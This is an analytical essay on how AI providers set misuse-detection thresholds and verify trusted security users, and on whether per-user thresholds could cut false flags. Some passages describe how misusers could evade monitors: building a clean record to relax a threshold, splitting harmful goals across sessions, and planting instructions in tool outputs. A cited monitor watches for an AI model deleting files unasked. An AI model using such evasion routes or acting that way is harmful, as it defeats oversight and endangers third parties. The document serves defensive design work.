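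The restriction can also affect people who did nothing to trigger it. Many companies build OpenAI's models into their own products through its API. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a temporary restriction may apply to the whole company unless the company attaches a separate identifier to each end user's requests. If it does, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

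OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds, but if it counts flags, a threshold that is lenient for a single person could be very strict for an organisation whose users OpenAI cannot tell apart. Suppose a company has 2,000 end users who each run five harmless sessions a week, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of sessions. The company would receive five false flags a week, while any one user would receive one about every eight years.

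Some systems have no human reviewer. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a fully automated process for Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several developers' models. Classifiers score requests and responses, and the software looks for recurring behaviour. AWS may then email the account holder to ask about their use of the service, and may suspend the account if they don't reply or won't comply with its rules. The account holder can explain the activity, but nobody at AWS reads the flagged conversation to check whether the classifier was right.

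Astra also has a monitor for the model's own misbehaviour, such as deleting files the user never asked it to touch. This monitor is more like a collision warning, because it partly protects the user. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user can sometimes review what happened and decide whether to continue, which a user flagged by the misuse monitor cannot do.

Some providers let users contest flags they think are mistaken. OpenAI's API restrictions last seven days, and customers who think one is mistaken can ask support to lift it sooner. Codex users can report wrongly rerouted requests with a feedback command. Anthropic has a similar process for security professionals it has already approved. In a September email about its verification programme, Anthropic (2026) invited users to submit suspected false positives through a form and said its team would review the specific block.

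Anthropic adds that this feedback helps it refine the safeguards, which many users share. A successful appeal may therefore improve the classifier for everyone without changing the threshold for the person who appealed. If the tester in the example won an appeal and made a similar request the next day, the classifier could flag it again.

### Stricter limits for suspected accounts

With Astra, OpenAI began to vary the model's own refusals by account. Astra refuses most dual-use security requests it would normally allow if they come from accounts assessed as higher risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained this adjustable boundary into the model. OpenAI also trained a stricter biology boundary for high-risk settings.

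OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for the same accounts, which should help them find misuse spread over several conversations. The added evidence could improve sensitivity, reducing both missed misuse and false flags. A stricter boundary, like a lower criterion, catches more misuse but also produces more false flags.

Stricter limits for suspected accounts are sensible if those accounts have a higher base rate of misuse, but OpenAI may mistake legitimate security work for a sign of bad intent. In the earlier example, the common threshold flagged 22% of a penetration tester's harmless sessions, and the threshold calculated for the riskier group of users would flag 49%. If OpenAI counted the extra flags as further evidence against the account, a mistaken assessment could lead to more flags that seemed to confirm it. OpenAI says it uses a variety of signals, which should reduce this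 danger, but it doesn't say whether it discounts flags caused by its own stricter limits.

### Looser limits for verified users

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why the company began verifying users that February. Someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to repair the software or break into it, and the wording doesn't show which. OpenAI now calls the verification programme Daybreak and has two levels of access, Blue and Red.

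In OpenAI's tests, approval for Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for red-teaming (simulated attacks on a system, with the owner's permission). The standard safeguards therefore stopped about 97% of the exploit tasks that Astra could otherwise complete. OpenAI chose these tasks to represent useful defensive work, so nearly all of those blocks were false flags in the sense used here.

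But these results don't describe what most approved users get. In a November help page, OpenAI says that Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue and that only Daybreak Red reduces its refusals. Blue users who want fewer refusals have to choose GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, which are cheaper and less capable.

An individual who wants Daybreak access needs a paid plan, proof of identity and a physical security key for signing in. The key matters because an account with looser limits is more valuable to a thief, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for. A user who no longer has a qualifying key registered can lose approval. If verification fails, support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks. OpenAI has also had to remove some individual users' access because of a technical error in its verification process, and asked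 them to apply again.

Anthropic expanded its equivalent in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels:

| Level | Who can apply | Work it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks |
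| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids | None |

Red Team applications currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation in collaboration with the US government.

These rules would exclude some honest users. A penetration tester who works alone can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. A small firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. An approved firm still needs separate permission to use the models for client work. Each requirement makes it harder for an attacker to pose as a professional, but also leaves more real professionals with the default limits.

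Approved users still have limits. Anthropic prohibits activities such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) at every level, and warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved security firm gets no extra freedom in biology. Approved users receive fewer flags, but by default they must accept that a human may review the conversations that still trigger one. Everyone enrolled is also subject to a data retention requirement. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

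Both companies have similar programmes for biology. OpenAI's is for vetted organisations, and the company considers the institution and the intended use before allowing riskier dual-use work. Anthropic's gives life scientists access to several models with more permissive biology safeguards.

Verification can determine which answers a customer gets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two newest Claude models share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. If approved, the tester's employer could get an answer from Mythos that Fable would block.

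### Whether good behaviour loosens the limits

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules, good behaviour alone does not loosen a user's limits. OpenAI tightens limits when an account looks suspicious, and both companies loosen them when a user applies and proves their identity. A temporary restriction may expire, but this only returns the user to the ordinary limits. Neither company describes raising the alert threshold for an accountant or a security researcher after a thousand harmless sessions.

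Users who had triggered many false flags triggered fewer after Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier, but as Anthropic describes it, the company redrew the boundary for every Fable user, whatever their history. OpenAI comes closer to a per-user threshold when it prompts a flagged user to apply for trusted access. The user's behaviour leads to the offer, but the decision to grant access still depends on verification.

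The providers may do more than they publish. OpenAI keeps a longer internal report on Astra's safeguards and withholds details that could help attackers. A provider would have an obvious reason to withhold a rule that rewarded good behaviour, because an attacker who knew about it could behave well until the limits loosened. OpenAI might also count a clean history in the user's favour when it assesses accounts. The public evidence therefore can't rule out a hidden adjustment.

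The published settings are also much coarser than a driver's personal threshold. A car can estimate reaction time to a fraction of a second and raise or lower the estimate after each response. OpenAI describes roughly four settings for security work: stricter limits for suspected accounts, the standard limits, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic has its default and three levels of verified access. These settings mostly change which kinds of tasks the safeguards allow, and neither company says it adjusts the score needed for a flag to each person.

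## Estimating a threshold for one user of an AI model

A provider could set a threshold for each user using most of the driver method, starting from the population's figures and moving towards the user's own as data arrive. But a car can measure the reaction times that determine whether a warning comes too late, so its designer can fix the miss rate and accept the resulting share of false warnings. Misuse of an AI model is rare, so almost all the sessions a provider sees are harmless. The provider can fix each user's false-alarm rate, but the miss rate then depends on how the classifier would score that user's misuse, and the provider has probably never seen any.

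### What to estimate

A user's history could help the provider estimate how the user's harmless sessions usually score, or how likely the user is to seek prohibited help.

A user's likelihood of misuse is hard to learn from a clean record. Suppose one user in 1,000 seeks prohibited help in a tenth of their sessions and nobody else does, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000 sessions. Suppose the classifier catches half of those sessions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Fifty sessions without a flag then divide the odds that a user is one of the misusers by about 13. With a sensitivity of 3, that would justify raising the threshold by about 0.85. But if the misusers seek prohibited help in only one session in 1,000, the same clean record reduces the odds by less than 3%, and the threshold should hardly change.

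A user's ordinary scores are easier to estimate than their probability of misuse, because every session produces a score. The example below therefore estimates the average score of each user's harmless sessions and uses the same probability of misuse for everyone.

### From the population to one user

The formula that weighted a driver's own average against the population's also works for scores. If τ² is the variance between users' averages, σ² is the variance of one user's sessions and n is the number of sessions observed, then

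w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

estimated mean = population mean + w × (user's average − population mean)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls an average based on little data towards the population average. The provider can estimate τ and σ from users with long histories.

Suppose the average user's harmless sessions average 0, with σ = 1 and τ = 0.8. A common threshold of 3.09 flags 0.1% of that user's harmless sessions. A malware analyst, who takes malicious programs apart to see how they work, might have harmless sessions that average 1.5, higher than about 97% of users. The common threshold flags 5.6% of the analyst's harmless sessions.

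If the analyst's first ten sessions also average 1.5, the weight is 6.4/7.4, or 0.86, and the estimated mean is 1.30. Adding the same margin of 3.09 gives a personal threshold of 4.39. Because the true mean is 1.5, this threshold flags about 0.2% of the analyst's harmless sessions, twice the target but far below 5.6%.

The average of ten sessions has a standard error of 0.32. If it came out that much too low, the threshold would be 4.11 and the false-alarm rate 0.45%. In their companion paper on drivers, Rakhshan and colleagues allow for such errors by adding the uncertainty about a driver's mean to the spread of the driver's reaction times. This makes the car warn earlier, the cautious choice. The same correction would make a misuse classifier more lenient, because it would raise the analyst's threshold to 4.52 and a completely new user's from 3.09 to 3.96, resulting in fewer flags. A provider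 more worried about misses would have to leave the correction out or apply it in the opposite direction.

### What the personal threshold misses

How much misuse the new threshold lets through depends on how an analyst's misuse would score. Misuse might add 3 to whatever the person normally scores, in which case the analyst's harmful sessions would average 4.5. Or it might average 3.5 whoever commits it, for instance if a request for working ransomware looks much the same from anyone. The table shows both possibilities, assuming that the sessions observed so far average exactly 1.5:

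| Sessions observed | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate if misuse adds 3 | Hit rate if misuse averages 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.09 | 5.6% | 92% | 66% |
| 1 | 3.68 | 1.5% | 80% | 43% |
| 5 | 4.23 | 0.3% | 61% | 23% |
| 10 | 4.39 | 0.2% | 54% | 19% |
| 50 | 4.54 | 0.1% | 48% | 15% |

If misuse adds 3 to a user's usual score, the classifier separates the analyst's harmful and harmless sessions as well as anyone else's. The common threshold was unusually strict for the analyst, and the personal one lowers the hit rate towards the 46% that applies to an average user. If misuse sessions instead average 3.5 for every user, the classifier's sensitivity is 3.5 for an average user but only 2 for the analyst. The personal threshold then removes most of the false flags, but also most of the correct ones.

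The severity of the method's drawbacks depends on which of these is closer to the truth. A provider could investigate this by recruiting security professionals whose ordinary scores it already has and asking them to make harmful requests, under supervision, during their normal work. The existing evidence is indirect. The probe that Alfano and colleagues tested was less sensitive on security requests than on whole conversations of all kinds, which looks more like the second possibility, but this result compares kinds of test material rather than users.

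Personal thresholds work better across all users than for the analyst. The common threshold of 3.09 flags 0.1% of an average user's harmless sessions but 0.8% of all harmless sessions, because users who score above average trip it much more often. The highest-scoring sixth of users receive about 80% of the false flags. If the provider knew every user's mean and set each threshold 3.09 above it, everyone's false-alarm rate would be 0.1%. The overall hit rate would fall only slightly, from 47% to 46% if misuse adds 3 to a user's score, and from 66% to 63% if misuse averages 3.5 for every user.

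Personal thresholds keep the overall hit rate up because low-scoring users get lower thresholds. An accountant whose harmless sessions average −1 would have a threshold of 2.09, which would raise their false-alarm rate from 0.002% to 0.1%. If the provider raised thresholds for high scorers but never lowered anyone's, the overall hit rate would fall to 36% or 54%. These figures also assume that misuse is equally common among all users. If misusers tend to be people whose ordinary work scores high, personal thresholds would miss more misuse.

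### Updating after reviews and appeals

Each session added to the baseline changes the estimate, so the provider has to decide which sessions to include. A flagged session may be misuse, so it should stay out until a reviewer clears it. If the provider permanently excluded every flagged session, it would discard the analyst's highest harmless scores and set the threshold slightly too low. If it included every flagged session, one harmful session scoring 4.5 among the first ten would raise the threshold by about 0.26.

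A successful appeal should therefore add the session to the baseline. Suppose the analyst's eleventh session scores 4.5, the classifier flags it, and a reviewer finds it harmless. The analyst's average rises to 1.77 and the threshold to 4.64, so a session with the same score the next day would pass. But if the reviewer clears a harmful session by mistake, the threshold would rise in the same way, and the next harmful session could pass too.

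Reviews also cover only part of the traffic. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a related problem with payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Missed fraud is usually discovered when a customer disputes the charge, but nobody finds out whether a blocked payment was legitimate. The system uses the outcomes of allowed payments that scored just below the blocking level to decide which blocked payments it could safely release. With AI misuse, flagged cases are easier to judge because a reviewer can read the request. Missed cases are harder to identify, since a user who got prohibited help has no reason to report it, and those sessions enter the baseline as harmless.

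The formula also assumes that a user's average stays the same. An analyst who moves into management would keep a lenient threshold for a long time unless the provider gave old sessions less weight. Using only the latest 20 sessions would let the threshold adjust to such changes, with a small loss of precision because the weight on the user's own average would be at most 0.93.

### How many sessions it takes

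Ten sessions give a reasonable estimate of the analyst's average, as five responses did for a driver's, but they are far too few to show that the resulting threshold works. A user with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 harmless sessions without a flag. The provider therefore needs about 3,000 flag-free harmless sessions to show with 95% confidence that one user's rate is below 0.1%. An engineer who starts four sessions every working day would take about three years to reach that number.

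A single false flag would raise the requirement to about 4,700 sessions. Even a user whose true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing the test by completing 3,000 sessions without a flag. The driver method also needs more data to check a threshold than to estimate it, but its target is a 1% miss rate, which would take about 300 recorded responses to confirm.

Without that evidence, the threshold depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail. If the standard deviation of the analyst's scores were 1.3 instead of 1, the threshold of 4.39 would flag 1.3% of harmless sessions, nearly seven times as many as expected. Ten sessions are too few to rule this out, because a standard deviation estimated from them has a standard error of about 24%. Alfano and colleagues set a threshold that flags 1% of benign traces (38 of 3,846), but few individual users could supply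 that many traces.

A provider can solve part of the problem by pooling data across users. Ten sessions from each of 300 malware analysts would be enough to test whether personal thresholds keep the average false-flag rate below 0.1%, but not whether they keep any particular analyst's rate below that.

The provider could also set the threshold by how many flags its reviewers can handle, instead of by a target rate. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) takes this approach because labelled attacks are too rare to calibrate against. Its system compares each login with the user's own past or with other users. This keeps the workload manageable but gives individual users no guarantee about false flags.

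### Thresholds that need less history

A provider could instead set thresholds by occupation. If it knew that malware analysts average 1.3, it could give a new analyst a threshold of 4.39 in the first session, rather than after ten sessions of personal history.

The value of knowing a user's occupation depends on how similar people in the same occupation are. If occupation explains three quarters of the variance between users, knowing it is worth about as much as five of the user's own sessions. That benefit is modest, but a group also supplies thousands of sessions quickly, so the provider can measure how often its members' harmless sessions score very high instead of assuming a bell curve. The provider can then start with the group's average instead of the population's and adjust it using each member's history.

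Putting a user in the wrong group can make the classifier miss more misuse. If an average user claimed to be a malware analyst and got the threshold of 4.39, the classifier would catch only 8% of that user's misuse instead of 46%, assuming that misuse adds 3 to the score. A verified role, such as those that trusted-access programmes check, is safer to rely on than a claimed one. It helps predict how the user's ordinary work will score, and it also makes a bad purpose less likely, which can justify raising the threshold further. However, a security manager who only writes reports would get the same lenient threshold as a colleague who handles malware every day.

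A threshold for each project could be more precise. The analyst would get a higher threshold for an authorised investigation, until it ended, and the ordinary one for everything else. Some evidence suggests that false flags depend on the kind of work. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that unfold over several messages, which flagged 121 of 10,066 benign conversations. Those flagged included role-play, discussions of what AI can do, and fiction with authority figures. A provider could allow for such uses without a baseline for each person if it could tell real fiction from a harmful request presented as a story.

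The driver research also gives a reason to make separate estimates for different kinds of work. In simulations by Rakhshan and colleagues, the estimate for one kind of event, such as a traffic light, depended more on a driver's responses to that kind of event than on responses to other kinds. Similarly, an analyst's routine coding sessions may be a poor guide to how their malware work will score. But dividing a user's history by project leaves fewer sessions for each estimate, so a new project would have to start from the user's overall average or the group's.

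### Systems that compare people with their own past

Fraud detection has used personal baselines for decades. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (1997), Fawcett and Provost studied phone cloning, in which a thief programs a customer's account numbers into another phone. Night calls from the Bronx were a useful sign of fraud for a customer in Hartford, Connecticut, but would have caused many false alarms for a customer who lived in the Bronx. Their system recorded each customer's normal use over 30 days, then measured how far each later day departed from it.

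The fraud detector classified 92% of customer-days correctly. Two alternatives also compared each customer with their own past but learned their fraud rules from all customers' calls pooled together, and they reached 88%. One in five customer-days in the test was fraudulent, so never raising an alarm would have scored 80%. The researchers also knew that the 30 days contained no fraud, because customers had checked their bills, whereas an AI provider can't be sure that a user's first month is free of misuse.

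More recent results from payment fraud suggest that even a short history can help. Tan and colleagues had language models judge 16,140 payments, first one at a time and then alongside the same user's recent payments. With one of the models, adding the history raised the share of fraud caught by 27 percentage points and the share of blocks that were correct by 7 points. Because both improved, a change in threshold can't explain the result.

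The model's advantage over a conventional classifier also grew with the length of the user's history. Across all payments, the language model's blocks were correct 0.9 percentage points less often than the classifier's. For users with at least one earlier payment, they were correct 7.5 points more often, and for those with at least three, 21.2 points more often. Tan and colleagues report only these differences, so the gap may have grown partly because the classifier did worse on users with longer histories. They suspect it had learned to treat such users as safer in general. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it trusted users with long records without checking what those records contained.

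A cloned phone is easier to detect than most AI misuse, because the thief is not the customer and behaves differently. Research on insider threats, which come from people who already have legitimate access, is closer in principle, but the evidence is thin. Khadka, Koirala and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-then-Verify*, added an invented attack from a compromised employee account to a real archive of company email. Comparing the employee's emails to each recipient with the employee's own past pattern raised the hit rate from 75.0% to 83.3% and the share of alarms that were true from 70.8% to 78.4%. The attack consisted of 24 emails, so the higher hit rate means that about two more were caught. As with the cloned phone, the attacker was not the account's owner.

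*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing personal thresholds. The researchers simulated a workplace with eight malicious insiders and adjusted each employee's alert threshold according to a trust score. Confirmed false alarms fell from 33.7 to 0.2 per run. But the researchers attribute this drop to a rule that required several kinds of evidence before the system confirmed an alert, which also slowed confirmation. The result therefore supports combining evidence more than it supports personal thresholds.

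Differences between users don't always mean that a personal threshold would help. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) reports results for individual users of a small network. For the four users with the most data, the system caught 80% to 87% of the periods of malicious activity, but only 29% to 47% of its alarms were true. For the user with the lowest share of true alarms, about 31% of activity periods were malicious, so an alarm gave no useful information, and that user needed a better detector rather than a higher threshold.

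*You Are Not My Teammate* (Lee and Kim, 2026) is a more direct test of comparing people with their own past. Lee and Kim looked for accounts in the online game League of Legends that someone other than the owner might be playing. For each of 100 accounts, they summarised 20 matches as a baseline and measured how far the next five departed from it. They adjusted several measures for the player's position in the team, much as a provider might adjust scores for the type of project. They applied one threshold on the size of the change to everyone, which has the same effect as a personal threshold on the behaviour itself.

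The method flagged 15 of the 100 accounts, and eight of ten others whose owners had followed instructions to change their style of play. Nobody knows how many of the 15 had changed hands. If none had, the false-alarm rate was 15% and the sensitivity (d′) about 1.9, much too low for a misuse classifier that screens millions of sessions. The instructions may also have made the ten owners easier to detect than real account sharers. Lee and Kim point out that prolonged misuse would become part of the baseline, making it harder to notice. The same problem would arise with someone who had misused an AI model since their first session.

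No published study appears to have tested personal misuse thresholds on users of a language model. The closest work applies the same threshold to every session. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) try to detect people who copy a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Their suspicion score rises with the length of a question, with words such as "define" and "explain", and with the number of questions in the session. They simulated four kinds of heavy but honest user: a medical student, a researcher, a technical support worker and someone preparing for an exam. The 95th percentile score in each group was between 0.52 and 0.57, below the threshold of 0.60. No honest session triggered the defence, and attackers averaged 0.86.

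A common threshold would be enough if real users behaved like this, but the separation between ordinary users' and attackers' scores is less secure than it looks. By the paper's formula, a long question containing "explain" would score above 0.60 once a session reached about 70 questions, and the simulated support and exam sessions had 80 and 100. The attackers' reported average is also slightly above 0.85, the highest score the formula allows. Because each session is scored separately, attackers who spread 500 questions over 20 sessions avoided most of the defence's effect. Dai and Dong suggest combining evidence across an account but leave that to future work, since it could bring back false flags on heavy users.

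*The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) proposes something closer to a personal threshold. Each caller of a language model would have a reputation based on past security events, with older events counting for less, and would gain access to more tools after a run of safe interactions. The paper does not test this scheme. It lists whether trust can be rebuilt safely this way as an open research question, and warns that the scheme could penalise users who are merely confused.

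## Where the comparison with drivers fails

A provider that relaxes a user's alert threshold after a run of harmless sessions gives misusers a reason to behave well for a while. Drivers have no similar reason to change how they brake, so a warning system can use their braking as evidence of how they normally drive.

### Users who want the classifier to stay silent

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes the general problem. People who know how a classifier works change what it measures, at some cost to themselves, to get a better result. For a misuser facing a threshold that relaxes with a clean record, the cost is the time and money spent on harmless sessions. Waiting pays when

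(H₀ − H₁) × (G + L) > n × c

where H₀ and H₁ are the hit rates before and after the threshold relaxes, G is what a success is worth to the misuser, L is what a flag costs them, n is the number of harmless sessions required and c is the cost of each.

In the earlier example, fifty sessions without a flag justified raising the threshold by 0.85. If the threshold starts at 3.09 and the classifier has a sensitivity of 3, this lowers the hit rate from 46% to 17%. Suppose a user gains $1,000 from a misuse attempt that succeeds and loses $200 from one that is flagged. Running fifty harmless sessions first then raises the expected value of an attempt by about $350, so it is worthwhile unless each session costs more than $7. Someone who already uses the model for ordinary work pays almost nothing extra for those sessions.

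Misusers who wait also weaken the evidence the provider relies on. The clean record divided the odds of misuse by 13 because most misusers would have triggered the classifier by then. If half of them wait, the same record divides the odds by less than 2 and justifies raising the threshold by only 0.2. A threshold based on how a user's work usually scores is less exposed to this problem, because good behaviour alone doesn't raise it.

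The provider could respond by limiting how far the threshold can relax. With a limit of 0.3, the hit rate falls only to 35%, yet about two thirds of an average user's false flags still disappear, compared with 96% under full relaxation. Honest users therefore get most of the benefit with much less than half the loss in hits that full relaxation would cause. For the gravest harms, the provider should allow no relaxation, because a misuser may value one success so highly that no realistic waiting period would deter them, and a single miss could outweigh everything honest users gain. Keeping the rule secret would help for a time, but *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) describes users and institutions as adapting to each other over many rounds, so secrecy would probably only delay the problem.

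A provider can also check people before it trusts them. The closest worked example comes from airports. Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, modelled a scheme in which travellers who pass a background check get lighter screening and screeners spend the time saved on everyone else. They assumed that ordinary screening stops 80 of every 100 attackers. The background check rejects 70% of the attackers who apply, along with 20% of the honest applicants. The table shows how many attackers out of 100 get through if the authorities relax screening by the best possible amount:

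| Share of attackers who apply | A quarter of travellers apply | Half of travellers apply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 19.8 | 16.7 |
| 100% | 20.0 | 19.6 |

The scheme never does worse than the original 20 in this table, but only because the authorities relax screening by the right amount. If every attacker and half of all travellers applied, cutting the screening of trusted travellers by three quarters would let about 26 attackers through. A better background check, which rejects 90% of attackers and 10% of honest applicants, reduces the 19.6 in the last row to 13.3. Jackson and colleagues keep at least a quarter of normal screening for everyone, a figure they admit is arbitrary, and consider repeating the background checks in case a trusted traveller later becomes a threat.

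The airport gains because screeners put the effort they save into checking other travellers. Flagging a malware analyst less often doesn't catch more misuse elsewhere unless the provider also lowers other users' thresholds or gives reviewers more time for the remaining flags.

### Who pays for a miss

The driver suffers most of the harm from a missed collision warning, although passengers and people in the car ahead may be hurt too. A designer can therefore give some weight to the driver's preference about when to be warned. With an AI model, false flags harm the user, but missed misuse harms strangers. An honest penetration tester and an intruder would both reasonably choose a threshold that no session could reach, so their preferences don't help the provider tell them apart or decide how much risk strangers should bear.

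The provider also has a stake in where the threshold is set, because it loses customers through false flags but bears only part of the damage from misuse. In the earlier example, if it counts only a tenth of that damage, the best criterion rises from 2.27 to 3.04 and the hit rate drops from 77% to 49%. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a similar split in lending, where a bad loan costs the lender money but a wrongly refused one mostly harms the applicant. D'Amour recommends reasoning explicitly about both harms.

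For misuse, a public standard or law would set how heavily to weigh a missed case, and the user's history would serve only to estimate how likely misuse is. Users could still have some choice about what happens when the classifier wrongly flags them, since that choice wouldn't change how much misuse it catches. Someone responding to a live cyberattack might prefer an immediate answer from a weaker model, while a researcher might prefer to wait for a reviewer.

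### What the provider never finds out

A driver soon sees whether the car ahead was stopping, but a reviewer can't see what a flagged user did with the AI's answer, so even a careful review may not establish whether the alert was correct. Unflagged sessions usually get no review.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. D'Amour encountered this problem while advising a small-loans company that had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved. The company could use those records to see what would happen under a stricter rule but not under a more lenient one, because it knew how the loans a stricter rule would refuse had turned out, but had no records for the extra loans a more lenient rule would approve.

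Before raising a user's threshold for misuse flags, the provider can count how many true flags it would lose by checking the reviewed flags between the old threshold and the new one. After the change, sessions in that range go unreviewed, so the provider can no longer tell how many true flags it would regain by lowering the threshold again.

The missing reviews can also make a lenient threshold seem justified. Suppose the provider raises a group's threshold from 2.27 to 3.04. The classifier then catches 49% of misuse instead of 77%, so confirmed misuse falls by more than a third even if the members behave exactly as before. A provider that mistook this for better behaviour would raise the threshold by another 0.15, then by smaller and smaller amounts until it settled at about 3.26, where the classifier catches 40% of misuse. The error would be worse if the provider's cost model left out undiscovered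 misuse altogether, because a higher threshold would then always look better. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) describes a cost model of this kind for lending and hiring, which leaves out rejected applicants because nobody sees how they would have turned out.

Random checks of unflagged sessions would give an unbiased estimate of missed misuse, but misuse is too rare for reviewers to learn much about one person this way. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and the threshold at 2.27, they would have to read more than 400,000 unflagged sessions to find ten misses.

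A less demanding response is to keep the ordinary threshold for a random tenth of the users who qualify for a relaxed one. Their flags would show what the relaxed threshold lets through. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) similarly uses natural differences between decision-makers, since a case that one leaves without a known outcome might have received an outcome from another. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial can measure the difference in errors between two systems in use, but can only set upper and lower limits for a system that nobody has deployed. The trial would therefore measure how much more misuse the relaxed threshold misses, but not how much scores too low to be flagged under either threshold.

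### Accounts that change hands

A car can also have several drivers, but a family is small, and the car can prompt the driver to identify themselves. An AI provider sees only the account, which several colleagues may share or an outsider may steal or buy. A threshold set for one person is then applied to someone else.

Suppose a malware analyst whose harmless sessions average a score of 1.5 shares an account equally with a colleague whose harmless sessions average 0. The account's baseline settles at 0.75 and its threshold at 3.84. The classifier then flags about 1% of the analyst's harmless sessions, ten times the target. If misuse adds 3 to the colleague's usual score, the classifier would catch 20% of the colleague's misuse, compared with 46% under a threshold based on the colleague's sessions alone.

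When the estimate for one driver is very poor, Rakhshan and colleagues say, the system uses the population's figures, as a conventional warning would. A provider could likewise return an account to the common threshold whenever its behaviour or sign-in details change sharply. A fairly crude detector could do this, even one that wrongly suspects 15% of accounts, as the method for finding shared game accounts may have done. An honest analyst with a new laptop would get more false flags for a few sessions but would not lose the account. Separate identifiers for each person and physical security keys would make such mistakes rarer. They can't protect against an approved user who later turns to misuse, so trusted status also needs an expiry date.

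### Harm spread over many requests

A collision warning concerns one event, and the driver's earlier braking only helps predict how the driver will respond next, whereas an AI user's earlier requests may be part of the misuse itself.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how well monitors handle this within a single conversation. The benchmark, from October, contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In others, a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool, such as an email it reads. The researchers marked a harm window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the moment it carries out the goal. They then compared 17 monitor configurations.

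On the split-up requests, a monitor that judged the agent's actions in the context of the whole conversation had an area under the ROC curve of 0.95. But action-based monitors first flagged the agent within the harm window in only 33% to 50% of cases. Most of the mistimed flags came too early. One monitor that judged the combined intent of the requests flagged 96% of the harmful transcripts, but only 17% at the right time.

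Pramod and colleagues found that the 21 early flags they examined often concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Honest users take such steps too, so a provider that stopped every conversation at that point would interrupt legitimate work. Knowing the user's role or recent sessions might help the provider decide whether to wait, but the benchmark doesn't test this because each transcript is a single conversation. Its results are also optimistic for a large service, because the monitors could flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, a hundred times the 0.1% rate in the earlier examples, and a single language model wrote all the agents' replies and tool outputs.

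For most of the models tested, the action-based monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused the first harmful step. These flags are false alarms if the monitor's job is to interrupt harm, because no harm was about to happen, but a refused harmful request is still relevant evidence about the user. A provider should therefore keep its estimate of the user separate from the score it uses to decide whether to stop the agent.

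Combining evidence from several sessions can improve detection. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) records which components of known harms a model has supplied in each session and adds them up for each user ID. On 336 scenarios, this raised the hit rate to 75.0%, from 44.6% when each session was checked separately, and about 95% of alarms were true with either method. Assuming half the scenarios were attacks, the false-alarm rate doubled to about 3.6%, but sensitivity still rose from about 2.0 to 2.5.

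However, the tally of requested components can only grow, so a security worker who legitimately asks for enough of them will eventually cross the threshold. A long history therefore makes a flag more likely, while a relaxing threshold would make it less likely. A verified role could explain some of the components. Deleting old components from the tally would also help, but it would help a patient misuser too.

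More history doesn't always improve judgement. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, gave a language model the full record of several sessions, and it falsely flagged 7 of 14 harmless cases that resembled attacks. When the same model saw only a selection of the most suspicious messages, it flagged 3. With this selection, it also caught 19 of 26 attacks instead of 13 in the version of the test where individual sessions revealed less. Fourteen harmless cases are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, but the result suggests that a provider should choose which parts of a user's history to use.

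### Equal thresholds or equal error rates

A single cutoff on the probability of misuse makes the best use of what the provider knows, but it can flag honest users in some groups far more often than in others. The same conflict arose over algorithms that help US judges decide whom to detain before trial.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) argue for a single cutoff in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. If the aim is to prevent violent crime without detaining people needlessly, the best rule detains everyone whose risk of committing a violent crime exceeds a fixed level, whatever their race. Any other rule that detained the same number of people would detain some lower-risk people and release higher-risk ones. A single cutoff also holds everyone to the same standard.

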